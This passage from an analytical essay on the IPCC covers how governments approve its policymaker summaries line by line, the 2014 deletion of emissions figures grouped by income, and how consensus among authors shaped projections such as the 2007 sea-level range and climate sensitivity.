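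The IPCC may still have mattered a good deal. Denial became embarrassing partly because the panel had stated a clear conclusion that governments endorsed, and journalists and campaigners could cite it against a company's claims. An assessment can push a firm to change its public position in this way even if none of its executives change their minds. This is the explanation for the departures most favourable to the IPCC that the evidence supports, and it doesn't require BP or Shell to have learned anything about the climate.

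Total was slower to change its position, and its statements wavered. After the merger it temporarily dropped Elf's emissions target. Thierry Desmarest, its chief executive, told managers at an internal seminar in 2002 that the scientific evidence was "not always convincing", although he favoured some moderation in emissions as a precaution. The company's reports over the next two years emphasised uncertainties. At a climate conference that Total organised in September 2006, Desmarest said that experts agreed warming was real and that the seriousness of the IPCC's reports was not in dispute.

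A change of leadership cannot explain the difference, because the same man spoke both times. He may have read more and been convinced. But France had adopted a target of cutting emissions by 75 per cent in the meantime, and his audience had changed from his own managers to one that included climate researchers and the press.

Total has consistently accepted the IPCC's authority since then. Bonneuil and colleagues find that the company also separated the role of science, which was to diagnose the problem, from the role of business, which was to solve it. From 2005 to 2009, Total invested more than $60 billion in finding and producing oil and gas.

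## How governments approve the summary line by line, and what that changes

Campaigners could use the IPCC's conclusions against oil companies partly because governments had endorsed them. Line-by-line approval gives the Summary for Policymakers political weight that a scientific paper lacks, and also gives every government a last chance to change the text.

### Before the session

The scientists who co-chair each working group oversee the drafting of its summary. Two authors from each chapter usually join the drafting team. *The Politics of Approval* reports that co-chairs want drafters who can summarise clearly and speak English confidently, because the drafters later explain the findings to delegates. Authors from 14 countries made up 60 per cent of the drafting teams for the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third.

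Governments influence the text well before they meet to approve it. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed mentions of fossil fuels as early as the outline. Governments' written comments on the drafts then show the authors which statements they will dispute. The authors and the Bureau check that each statement is traceable to the evidence and does not cross a "red line". De Pryck warns that authors may censor themselves at this stage, though some keep a disputed statement and fight for it. Nobody can measure how much they leave out, because statements they never write don't appear in any draft.

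After the last written comments arrive, the drafting team has about two weeks to revise the summary. The co-chairs decide when to release the new version. Releasing it early gives governments time to prepare stronger objections, but if it comes late, delegates complain that they have not had time to read it, and the bad feeling carries over into the session. Governments often receive it only a day before the session, and occasionally only an hour before.

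This schedule favours governments with staff to spare. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing countries and countries in transition that replied said they had reviewed none of the products of the third or fourth assessment, compared with one in eight developed countries. The true share for developing countries is probably higher, because so few of them replied.

### How an objection moves through the session

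An approval session lasts about five days in person, although the sessions for the Sixth Assessment Report took place online over two weeks. Staff project the text at the front of the hall and highlight the passage under discussion in yellow. The authors of that passage join the chair on the podium, explain what they have revised and point to the supporting evidence in the long report. Delegates ask questions or request changes, and the chair presses them for specific wording. De Pryck's flowchart of the process shows what happens next:

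1. The authors say whether the proposed wording agrees with the long report, and suggest alternatives if it does not. If everyone is satisfied, the chair moves on.
2. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, which has its own room and two delegates as neutral chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.
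3. The group brings its wording back to the full session, where any delegation can object again.
4. If a few delegations still object, the summary or the minutes can record their disagreement. If many do, governments delete the passage.

Most requests end at the first step. De Pryck, who observed the panel's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, finds that most comments make the summary clearer and that some give authors a "reality check" on abstract statements.

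The authors have a strong right to reject wording, but it gives them less power over deletions. De Pryck writes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. When delegates propose a sentence that contradicts a chapter, an author can point to the page, but it is much harder to show that leaving a sentence out contradicts the report. A government that can't weaken a finding can therefore still try to remove it, and its chances improve as time runs out.

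Authors can resist a deletion by threatening to resign. The philosopher John Broome, a lead author, recalls that governments nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice from the summary of the 2014 Synthesis Report. The authors said they would resign, which "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides settled the next day. This worked because the delegates wanted to keep the authors, but a team that threatened to leave over every paragraph would soon lose credibility.

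A rule from 1991 asks governments to make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, to explain their differing views and record them on request. In principle, a single government can't block a sentence. Delegates dislike seeing their country named in the summary, so they usually ask to have their reservations put in the minutes, which fewer people read. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection to a sentence when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. The rule puts much less pressure on a large group that objects together than on an isolated government.

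Discussion of a sentence ends when nobody asks to speak. De Pryck quotes a description of this silence as a "suspension of disagreement", which is more accurate than "agreement".

Approval of the summary can also change the long report. Under the IPCC (2024) rules, authors may make substantive changes to the chapters after acceptance only to make them consistent with the approved summary, and the changes must be identified in writing. Santer's critics and defenders had no rule this clear to cite in the chapter 8 dispute.

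### The 2014 dispute over how to group countries

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary of the Fifth Assessment Report, while also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission limits only for developed countries, which the climate convention lists in its Annex I. Emissions in several countries outside that list had since grown rapidly. The draft summary included figures that grouped countries by income.

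An accurate chart can group countries by the Kyoto division or by income, but the two groupings support different arguments. The Kyoto division puts China and the poorest African countries in one group and draws attention to the past emissions of rich countries. Income groups separate the fast-growing economies from the poorest countries, which makes the recent emissions of the fast-growing economies easier to see. A negotiator who wanted new commitments from China would therefore prefer income groups, while one who wanted to keep the Kyoto division would prefer a chart that uses it.

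Governments had set out these positions in their written comments. China objected that the draft showed recent emissions "in a selective manner", arguing that the 2000 to 2010 period was highly sensitive to the choice of start and end years. It asked for long-term totals and emissions per person as well. Another comment asked the authors to delete a clause saying that the Kyoto Protocol did not directly regulate developing countries' emissions, which had grown rapidly.

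Commenters on the other side wanted more about recent growth, including the role of Asian coal. One pointed out that China, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had emissions per person similar to those of some Annex I countries. Another called it "biased and factually incorrect" to say that developed countries bore much of the causal responsibility for climate change, since developing countries had produced 48 per cent of emissions between 1850 and 2010. That figure does not refute the claim, because developed countries produced the other 52 per cent with a minority of the world's people.

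The IPCC removed the country names from most of these comments. *The Politics of Approval* sorts the comments into the two camps by comparing them with positions governments took at later meetings. The sorting is plausible, but it is an inference for every comment except the Chinese one.

A contact group worked on the question for three days without resolving it. Governments then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs, including references to the relevant parts of the long report. Those who opposed the income groups said they were worried that policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations on a new climate agreement. They were objecting to how others would use the figures, not to their accuracy.

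Governments also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped draft it, called the session "exceptionally frustrating". He wrote that delegates in the closed small groups made their motives clear and "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances in international negotiations". He complained to the Bureau in a letter, which he later published on his blog with the deleted text.

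### What the authors thought had gone wrong

Several authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, along with commentaries that disagreed about the remedy. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi argued for taking the grouping of countries more seriously and, according to De Pryck, for giving more attention to the chapters and the Technical Summary, a longer summary that governments do not approve line by line. Victor later proposed that bodies independent of the IPCC and free of government influence handle the most controversial political questions.

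Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. In their view, scientists should chart the possible routes and leave the choice to governments. The comparison does not fit the dispute well, because the governments disagreed about how to draw the map.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha called country grouping "perhaps the single most contentious issue", because it was linked to national commitments under the new agreement. They wanted scientists and governments to work together more closely on future summaries, and opposed insulating the science from politics, because the choice of how to present data can have political consequences even if every number is right. This makes it harder to describe the deletion simply as politicians removing facts, since the scientists who drafted the summary had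 also made a choice, and some governments had reason to think it favoured their opponents.

Deleting the figures left readers with less information than either side had offered. The summary could have shown emissions by income group, by Kyoto category, per person and as a historical total, which would have met most of China's written request. The material stayed in the full report, but authors know that almost nobody except reviewers, peers and students reads a whole chapter.

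Governments can also have good reasons to refuse a text. In 1995 developing countries rejected material for a mitigation summary that valued a statistical life more highly in rich countries than in poor ones, and the working group had to hold an extra session. Economists can explain how they reach such figures, but the figures depend on a moral judgement as well as data.

The 2014 contact group gave opponents three days to work through the same evidence with its authors, and there is no sign that anyone changed their mind. They disagreed about who should cut emissions, which is a policy core belief, and they still disagreed more than a decade later. Third World Network reports that at the 2025 talks on the outline of the next physical science report, there were requests to mention historical emissions alongside carbon budgets, the amounts the world can still emit while staying within a given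 temperature limit.

### How much the text changes

Accounts of a bitter session do not show how often such sessions happen. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments reviewed with the final summaries for all eight reports of the fourth and fifth assessments, excluding words in figures and tables.

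| Summary | Growth in length | Words deleted for every 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2007 | 25% | 7 |
| Impacts, 2007 | 17% | 47 |
| Mitigation, 2007 | 53% | 11 |
| Synthesis, 2007 | 31% | 17 |
| Physical science, 2013 | 20% | 13 |
| Impacts, 2014 | 25% | 12 |
| Mitigation, 2014 | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis, 2014 | 35% | 9 |

Every summary grew during approval, and only two, the 2007 impacts summary and the 2014 mitigation summary, also lost a large amount of text. Mach and colleagues count three whole figures and ten panels of others among the losses from the 2014 summary, while other accounts give four figures. They describe both sessions as unusually tense. The 2007 session ran a day over, and some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had ever attended.

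Passages on sensitive subjects usually grew longer during approval. In the 2013 physical science summary, the passage on the apparent slowdown in warming since the late 1990s grew from 54 words to 128, and the passage on cumulative emissions, which matter for any limit on warming, grew from 145 to 275. Governments could also treat the same subject differently in different sessions. Drafts of two of the 2014 summaries had a box on Article 2 of the climate convention, which commits countries to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Governments approved a longer version of the box in the impacts summary but deleted it from the Synthesis Report summary. Mach and colleagues think the way the chairs manage a session partly explains such differences.

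Of the 886 changes counted in the 2014 summary on impacts, authors made 598 before the approval session, mostly to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. The 288 changes made during the session more often added policy-relevant material and examples, or adjusted emphasis and balance. These were about a third of the changes but accounted for nearly half of the summary's growth in length.

These results suggest that governments rarely rewrite summaries wholesale, but the analysis has limits. Mach and colleagues sorted the changes by purpose using their own close knowledge of that summary, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced it. None of their eleven categories covers protecting a negotiating position, so a change made for that reason would have to be classed as something else, such as balance or policy relevance.

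Counting words also misses small changes to calibrated language, the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for confidence and probability. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried and failed to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. "Very likely" meant a probability above 90 per cent and "likely" one above 66 per cent, so deleting "very" would have made one of the report's most important findings much weaker.

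A longer summary is not necessarily a better one. Mach and colleagues think the added explanations and examples may make summaries more useful to policymakers. But *The Politics of Approval* suggests that some governments may have wanted to make the 2022 mitigation summary, which grew from 31 pages to 53, harder to use. Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about emissions. The word leaves room for fossil fuels whose carbon dioxide is captured, so adding it changes the meaning as well as the length.

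### Whose comments authors accept

Some governments have more success than others when they comment on a draft. Crippa and Bayer's *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026) examines the written comments on the 2022 mitigation summary. Governments submitted 4,954 comments, and the main analysis uses about 3,640 of them. The United States sent the most of these, 540, followed by France, Britain and Germany. IPCC authors accepted about 31 per cent of the comments in some form, and 8 per cent led to a deletion.

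Crippa and Bayer linked each comment to the authors responsible for the passage, then checked how many of them worked in the country that sent it. Comments were more likely to be accepted when more of the authors were from the same country. The estimated chance of acceptance rose from 43 to 63 per cent when academics from the commenting country made up about a third of the team. The chance of a deletion rose from 4 to 8 per cent, but the statistical evidence for that increase is weaker.

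They explain the pattern by career incentives. Governments appoint experts to prestigious posts and decide which research areas get money, and many authors would like IPCC reports to highlight their own field. An author may therefore favour a comment from their own country without any pressure from officials. About two-thirds of the IPCC authors who answered their survey said the reports influence national research strategies and funding priorities, and only 10 per cent considered the summaries purely scientific.

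Crippa and Bayer's method does not fully exclude a simpler explanation, which is that a country strong in a subject may have more authors on that section and also send better comments about it. They allow for general differences between countries and between sections, and for the length, readability and vocabulary of comments. None of these adjustments captures British expertise in energy demand, for example, if that is why Britain has both the authors and the good comments.

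Their evidence against direct pressure is also weaker than it looks. They find no significant effect for authors who work for ministries, companies or other international organisations, and take this as a sign that officials do not simply follow orders. But for accepted comments, once they allow for differences between countries, the estimate for this group is about the same size as the one for researchers as a whole, only less precise. The data therefore do not show that the groups behave differently.

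An experiment could have settled the matter by keeping the quality of the comments constant. Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 authors from the last two assessments to take a survey. They analysed the experiment using 167 of the 225 who responded. Each author saw six invented statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. The survey attributed about half of the comments, chosen at random, to the author's own government.

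Authors were slightly less likely to accept comments from their home country than other comments, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Crippa and Bayer call the test "heavily under-powered" and estimate that it needed about 400 people. The 19 authors who were not researchers rejected comments from their home country more often, but that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

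Crippa and Bayer suggest that in the actual process authors decide in teams and can cite the long report to justify themselves, which makes favouritism harder to see, while authors who answer a survey alone may try harder to look impartial. Crippa and Bayer admit that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. The link between nationality and acceptance is fairly well established for one summary, but the reason for it isn't yet clear.

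### Which way the changes lean

In 2001 the US National Research Council reviewed that year's physical science report and judged that the summary put more emphasis on areas of concern, and less on the reasons for uncertainty, than the full report did. It attributed the shift to scientists and policymakers working on the summary together. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about approval, which is that governments weaken the science. Lindzen, who had objected to the summary's treatment of his chapter, sat on the committee that wrote the review. American authors told the committee that the senior chapter authors had consented to every change and that most changes had made little difference.

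The review covers only one summary and reflects a committee's judgement of emphasis, not a count. It is still useful evidence that approval does not always make the text more cautious. Delegates who want urgent action attend too. In the sessions for the Sixth Assessment Report, Caribbean states often spoke in support of the authors and raised the 1.5°C goal, the damage from warming and the need to act quickly.

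More recent complaints are about missing text. According to press reports that compared leaked drafts with the approved summaries of 2022 and 2023, governments removed a reference to "vested interests" as an obstacle to climate action, along with text on the benefits of plant-based diets. A leaked draft, if genuine, can prove that a phrase was later removed, but not who removed it or why. Authors may have dropped it on their own initiative, in response to written comments, or during the session. In the one summary for which Mach and colleagues separated the changes by stage, two-thirds came before the session.

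The IPCC publishes governments' comments, which can fill some of the gaps. In one comment in Crippa and Bayer's data, Argentina asked for the 2022 mitigation summary to say "low carbon options" instead of "plant-based diets". Argentina therefore did object to the phrase, but this comment does not explain the reported removal, because the researchers' coders found that the IPCC authors had neither adopted the request nor deleted text in response.

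The session is harder to reconstruct. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names the countries that speak in the full session but does not attribute what delegates say in contact groups and huddles, where they settle the most difficult passages. Text missing from the summary may also survive in the long report, so anyone comparing the versions should check there before calling a finding suppressed.

### Does approval create ownership?

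The main defence of line-by-line approval is that it gives governments ownership of the findings, committing them to conclusions they have approved themselves. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that the world's governments had approved the 2007 report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Field and Vicente Barros, who led the working group on impacts for the Fifth Assessment Report, wrote that approval sessions "generate broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change". Pauline Riousset and colleagues write that documents negotiated by governments have a "perceived binding force".

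The argument assumes that governments that approve a summary understand it, feel bound by it, and later cite it. The evidence differs for each assumption.

Delegates who take an active part in a session probably understand the text, since most of the discussion is about what terms mean. Some delegates build up deep knowledge. David Warrilow, for example, represented Britain from 1995 to 2016, often suggested clearer wording, and also negotiated on scientific issues for the EU in the UN climate talks.

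Most governments are much less involved. On average, 111 have attended the approval of each Synthesis Report, and only 42 have attended every one for which participant lists are available. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 59 per cent were represented by a single delegate. One person cannot attend several contact groups at once or stay alert through successive nights. In the Sixth Assessment's working group sessions, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions by the most active governments.

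Delegates' understanding may not spread far beyond the delegation either. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British parliamentarians underestimate how soon global emissions must peak, a key message of the IPCC's summaries. Britain's government is among the most active in the IPCC, so if approval spread understanding from delegates to lawmakers, it should have done so there. But parliamentarians do not approve the summary, and ministers may know it better.

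De Pryck cites the American statement of 2018 and the later refusal to "welcome" the 1.5°C report as evidence that governments can approve a summary without accepting it. But it is easier to notice a government disowning a summary in public than one keeping quiet because it feels bound by a finding it approved.

Saudi Arabia's conduct in the IPCC suggests that approved findings constrain governments to some extent. Its delegates questioned the certainty of human-caused warming for years, including in 2007. By the sessions for the 2022 report, they had mostly moved on to limiting what the summary said about cutting emissions and phasing out fossil fuels. They may have concluded that reopening settled findings was no longer worth the effort. This is only a change in position, and the growing evidence could have caused it without the approval process.

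A better test would compare governments that attended an approval session with similar governments that did not, to see which later disputed the findings in the UN talks. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

IPCC material can shape climate negotiations even when governments haven't approved it line by line. A chapter of the full 2007 mitigation report, which hadn't gone through that approval, included the "Bali Box", a suggestion for how developed and developing countries might share emission cuts. Negotiators discussed it at the Bali conference that year and eventually rejected it, though an approved version might have been harder to reject.

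Civil society groups also cite the summaries against governments, as evidence in climate lawsuits. De Pryck attributes part of the summaries' value in court to their political status. A government's approval of the text matters to these groups whether or not the government believes it.

Governments that opposed the income groups in 2014 said they did so because they expected others to cite the summary, and this is the best evidence of that expectation. Governments would not have argued for three days over a summary that had no influence on the talks. This is a problem for supporters of line-by-line approval, because the political weight they value also gives governments a reason to remove whatever might be used against them. In 2014, that was the information most relevant to the agreement they were about to negotiate.

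## What agreement costs in accuracy

The governments that met in Berlin in 2014 deleted figures that nobody had shown to be wrong. But a summary can mislead readers even when governments don't change it, because the scientists who draft it must agree with each other and may settle on something other than their best estimate to do so.

IPCC authors choose the numbers, so a bad compromise among them can make a number too low or too high, or leave it out. Governments find it easier to delete a sentence than to change a number in it, so their bargaining is more likely to make a summary incomplete than false.

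Participants disagree about what author consensus should be. In his chapter on scientific consensus in De Pryck and Hulme's volume, Mike Hulme finds that some describe it as a lowest common denominator, while others say it captures the full range of expert opinion. Before the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" but did not say exactly what that meant or how to do it.

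### Five experts and one number

Suppose five experts each estimate an upper limit for sea-level rise this century, meaning a level they think the sea has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Their estimates are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres, and the mean is 1.18. If the chair asks how large a rise everyone accepts as a serious possibility, the answer is 0.6 metres, because the expert with the lowest estimate will go no higher. Yet the other four all think the sea has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing 0.6 metres.

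The answer is low partly because of how the chair asked the question. If the chair had asked for a level that everyone was confident the sea would stay below, the answer would have been 2.0. Agreement therefore understates a risk only when the group treats the smaller figure as the safe one and expects anyone with a larger figure to prove it.

The same five experts can arrive at several different figures:

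| What the group does | Upper limit (metres) |
|---|---|
| Averages all five estimates | 1.18 |
| Keeps only what everyone accepts | 0.60 |
| Leaves out the two highest, because they depend on ice-sheet changes that no model can calculate | 0.80 |
| Goes halfway between the mean and the 0.6 in an earlier report | 0.89 |
| Averages the estimates after the highest expert, afraid of being called alarmist, says 1.5 | 1.08 |
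| Reports every estimate | 0.6 to 2.0 |

The mean may be wrong. If the expert who said 0.6 knows the subject best, every other figure in the table is too high. Staying close to an earlier report also makes sense if its evidence still holds, since it amounts to giving new estimates a low weight in the updating formula. But a city planning a sea wall needs to know that one expert in five estimates as much as 2 metres, and only the last row includes that information.

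Governments could then weaken the text further without making anything in it false. Suppose the draft puts the upper limit at about 1.2 metres, with estimates from 0.6 to 2.0. A delegation that dislikes the 2.0 cannot make the scientists change it to 1.0, but it might persuade the session to delete the range for brevity.

### The sea-level range of 2007

In its 2007 summary of the physical science, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099, depending on emissions. It noted in the table's heading that this range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Models could estimate reasonably well how much ice sheets would melt at the surface, but not how much ice they would lose by sliding faster into the sea. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, and the IPCC assumed that this flow would keep adding water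 at its 1993–2003 rate.

Stefan Rahmstorf, a co-author of the later study of Exxon's forecasts, broke the range into its components on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007). In the scenario with the highest emissions, the best estimate was 28 centimetres from the expansion of warming seawater and 12 from melting glaciers. Snowfall and surface melting on the ice sheets subtracted 3, because in the models Antarctica gained more ice this way than Greenland lost. Faster ice flow added 3. The total was 40 centimetres, with no net contribution from the two ice sheets.

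*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), which draws on interviews with ice-sheet scientists and assessment authors, lists three alternatives that were open to the IPCC authors. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models with warnings attached, presented several rough estimates side by side, or labelled their range a probable lower bound. Brysse and colleagues say that the IPCC authors chose the least alarming option, which is not quite right, because they also considered the possibility that the recent speed-up in ice flow would fade, which would have lowered the projection by 2 centimetres. But if ice flow grew in step with temperature, it would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper end, so most of what they left out lay above their range.

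Several authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available. The literature on rough estimates was new, and much of it had missed the deadline. Some authors also defended the assessment in public. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science* by Susan Solomon and colleagues, accused critics of misleading readers about sea level. The summary did say that larger values "cannot be excluded" and that nobody could yet give a best estimate or an upper bound.

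The critics were Michael Oppenheimer, the physicist who had followed the early assessments for an environmental group, and three co-authors. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table but often ignore the qualifications, and that people were citing the 59 centimetres without any. Solomon had described the summary accurately, but people were using it as Oppenheimer said. Some articles reported that the IPCC had cut its upper estimate from 88 centimetres to 59, although the 88 in the 2001 report had included some uncertainty about ice and the 59 did not.

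Government consensus played a different part in Paris than in Berlin. Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation at the Paris approval session, says it proposed taking the ice-flow guess out of the table so that readers could see what the range covered. This would have lowered the numbers slightly. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors said they could not recalculate the range quickly. The Germans also failed to get the summary to mention that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving an average of 1.2 millimetres a year from 1961 to 2003 when the actual figure was 1.8. Rahmstorf was not a neutral witness, since he had published a higher projection, but on his account the authors set the range and at least one government tried to make its limits clearer.

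The table could also mislead readers because its temperature and sea-level projections rested on different assumptions. The temperature projections went up to 6.4°C because they allowed for warming to weaken the land's and ocean's uptake of carbon dioxide. The sea-level projections left that effect out and covered warming only up to 5.2°C. Rahmstorf estimated that correcting the mismatch would add about 15 centimetres to the upper end of the sea-level range. Adding the 20 centimetres for faster ice flow as well raises the upper end to 94 centimetres.

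The 2007 summary left out the West Antarctic ice sheet. In the 2001 report, the authors had agreed that its rapid collapse this century was very unlikely, and the summary gave a figure for its possible contribution to sea level in later centuries. New observations then broke up that agreement, as Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer showed in a paper whose abstract appears in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) presume that the ice sheet was omitted because the authors no longer agreed about it. If so, readers lost the warning just as specialists were finding new reasons to reconsider the danger.

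### What later reports did with the ice

Later assessments give some idea of how much the 2007 range left out. The table compares each report's projections for its highest-emissions scenario.

| Report | Range (metres) | End date | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 | 2090–2099 | Recent flow held constant, with a possible extra 0.1 to 0.2 in the text |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 | 2100 | An estimate included, with a warning that collapse of parts of Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
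| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 | 2100 | Poorly understood processes left out of the range, with a separate warning of a rise approaching 2 metres |

The reports use different starting periods and range definitions, and the later end date accounts for several centimetres. Even so, the top of the range rose by almost 40 centimetres between 2007 and 2013 and then barely changed. The extra 20 centimetres mentioned in the 2007 text would have closed only half of that gap. Scientists outside the IPCC had raised their estimates sooner. By early 2010, RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and six papers that concluded the rise might exceed a metre by 2100. The one notable exception was a paper that its authors had withdrawn because of numerical errors.

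The 2007 range was a poor guide to what specialists thought possible at the time, which is a fair criticism of a document meant to report their views. This does not prove the range was wrong, because nobody can yet measure the sea level of 2100. Researchers also knew less about ice in 2007 than in 2013, so even authors free to disagree might have given lower figures in the earlier report.

### A range that stayed put for forty years

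Climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, is the usual example of scientists staying near an earlier estimate. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The IPCC repeated that range in its first three assessments. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, returned to the old range in 2013, and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021.

Psychologists call this kind of attachment anchoring. People who start from a familiar number tend to adjust it too little when new evidence arrives. Hulme reports that Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range had "anchored" the scientific terms of the policy debate. Brysse and colleagues suggest that anchoring also led scientists to discount surprising results. A 2005 experiment that ran many versions of a simplified climate model gave a probability of nearly 5 per cent that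 sensitivity exceeds 8°C, but the 2007 report did little to explore what that would mean.

However, long stability is weak evidence of error, since an estimate may survive forty years of research because it was a good one. The 2021 range lies entirely within the 1979 range, and its best estimate of 3°C is also the value that the 1979 panel thought most probable. The 2007 summary gave an assessed "likely" range for the first time, which attached a stated probability to what had been an informal judgement.

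The 2013 change shows a different way that agreement can reduce accuracy. Studies of observed warming pointed to low values and models pointed to higher ones, so the IPCC widened its range to cover both and declined to give a best estimate. This was honest about the disagreement, but it made the uncertainty look larger than the IPCC judged it to be in 2021. In the model by Freeman and colleagues, a policymaker who adopts a wider range becomes more willing to pay for climate action, so this kind of compromise could make the problem look either more or less urgent.

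### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think that scientists, particularly in large assessments, lean towards the less alarming answer. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a mild one. Statistical convention has a similar slant, since researchers usually guard more carefully against reporting an effect that does not exist than against missing a real one.

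Their evidence comes mainly from earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations. The 2001 report, for example, projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any of the models in the 2007 report had simulated. Those projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

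This evidence is weaker than it seems. Brysse and colleagues treat a 2007 paper by Rahmstorf and others and a 2009 review, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, as independent, but Rahmstorf was an author of both, and Brysse and colleagues concede that much of the data overlaps. The cases are also few, and some cover only a decade or two. In 2007 the IPCC expressed slightly more concern about hurricanes than a panel of ten experts did three years later. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overstated both the warming and the sea-level rise that followed.

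The interviews show how fear of attack might lead scientists to understate risks. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than they expected and no hole appeared. A newspaper editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told the researchers that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought the attacks on Santer after the chapter 8 dispute had made later authors more cautious.

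Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones they published. That would be a serious gap between private belief and agreed text, but Shanklin was describing what climate scientists thought, and the paper does not include their private estimates. Researchers could test his claim by asking authors for their own figures before and after they agree on a common one.

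Outside pressure cannot fully explain the pattern if it also occurs where nobody has a political stake. Brysse and colleagues note that many palaeontologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular. Rewards within science may also favour caution. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalled that colleagues who called an early warning about West Antarctica alarmist "were treated as being more authoritative". He was relying on memory and had warned about the ice sheets himself.

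Some of the underestimates may have a simpler cause than fear of drama. When scientists leave a process out of a model because they cannot calculate it, they in effect set it to zero, and the answer will be too low if that process makes matters worse. Oppenheimer and colleagues recall that ozone researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions and omitted them from nearly all models. Those reactions proved essential to explaining the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985.

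An omission can also tilt a result the other way. In extracts that Grist reprinted, Oppenheimer and colleagues note that most models of the cost of cutting emissions leave out the technical progress that climate policies would encourage. Leaving it out could make cuts look too expensive, which can make inaction look more attractive.

### Errors in the other direction

The best-known error in an IPCC report overstated a risk. The chapter on Asia in the 2007 report on impacts called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high", citing a report by the campaign group WWF rather than a peer-reviewed study. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast, and in January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the passage rested on poorly substantiated estimates.

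Too few people had examined the sentence, which was in a long chapter and never reached the Summary for Policymakers. Agreement did not cause this error in the way it shaped the sea-level range. An author who insisted on wording that every glaciologist would accept would have removed the sentence. Keeping only what everyone accepts can therefore prevent exaggeration as well as cause understatement.

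Critics used the mistake against the whole report. *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States* (2010) replied that, alongside hundreds of unchallenged statements, the report contained only a handful of misstatements, none of which undermined the finding that the climate was warming. That is a fair defence of the main conclusion, but the number of unchallenged statements does not measure the report's accuracy, because critics had probably never examined many of them.

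Temperature projections have been accurate. Between 1990 and 2005 the world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, within the 0.15 to 0.3°C that the IPCC's earlier reports had projected. More broadly, Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, told Science Feedback, a site on which scientists review news coverage, that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. He was responding to an essay claiming that scientists had badly underestimated climate change. Global temperature is an average over the whole planet, and several kinds of evidence bear on it, so authors can agree about it without leaving much out.

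Lindzen and Christy thought the reports overstated the danger, and the US National Research Council found in 2001 that the summary emphasised concern more than the chapters did. The 2001 assessment could give worrying findings too much prominence and still project a slower rise in sea level than satellites were measuring, so complaints about emphasis and complaints about figures need to be checked separately.

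### Calibrated language and unlikely disasters

The IPCC's main defence against false agreement is its calibrated language, which lets authors say how sure they are instead of choosing between a bare claim and silence. Since the Fifth Assessment Report all three working groups have used the same guidance. An author team first judges how much evidence supports a finding and how far it agrees. The team can then express its confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". If it can also put a number on the probability, it uses the likelihood scale:

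| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
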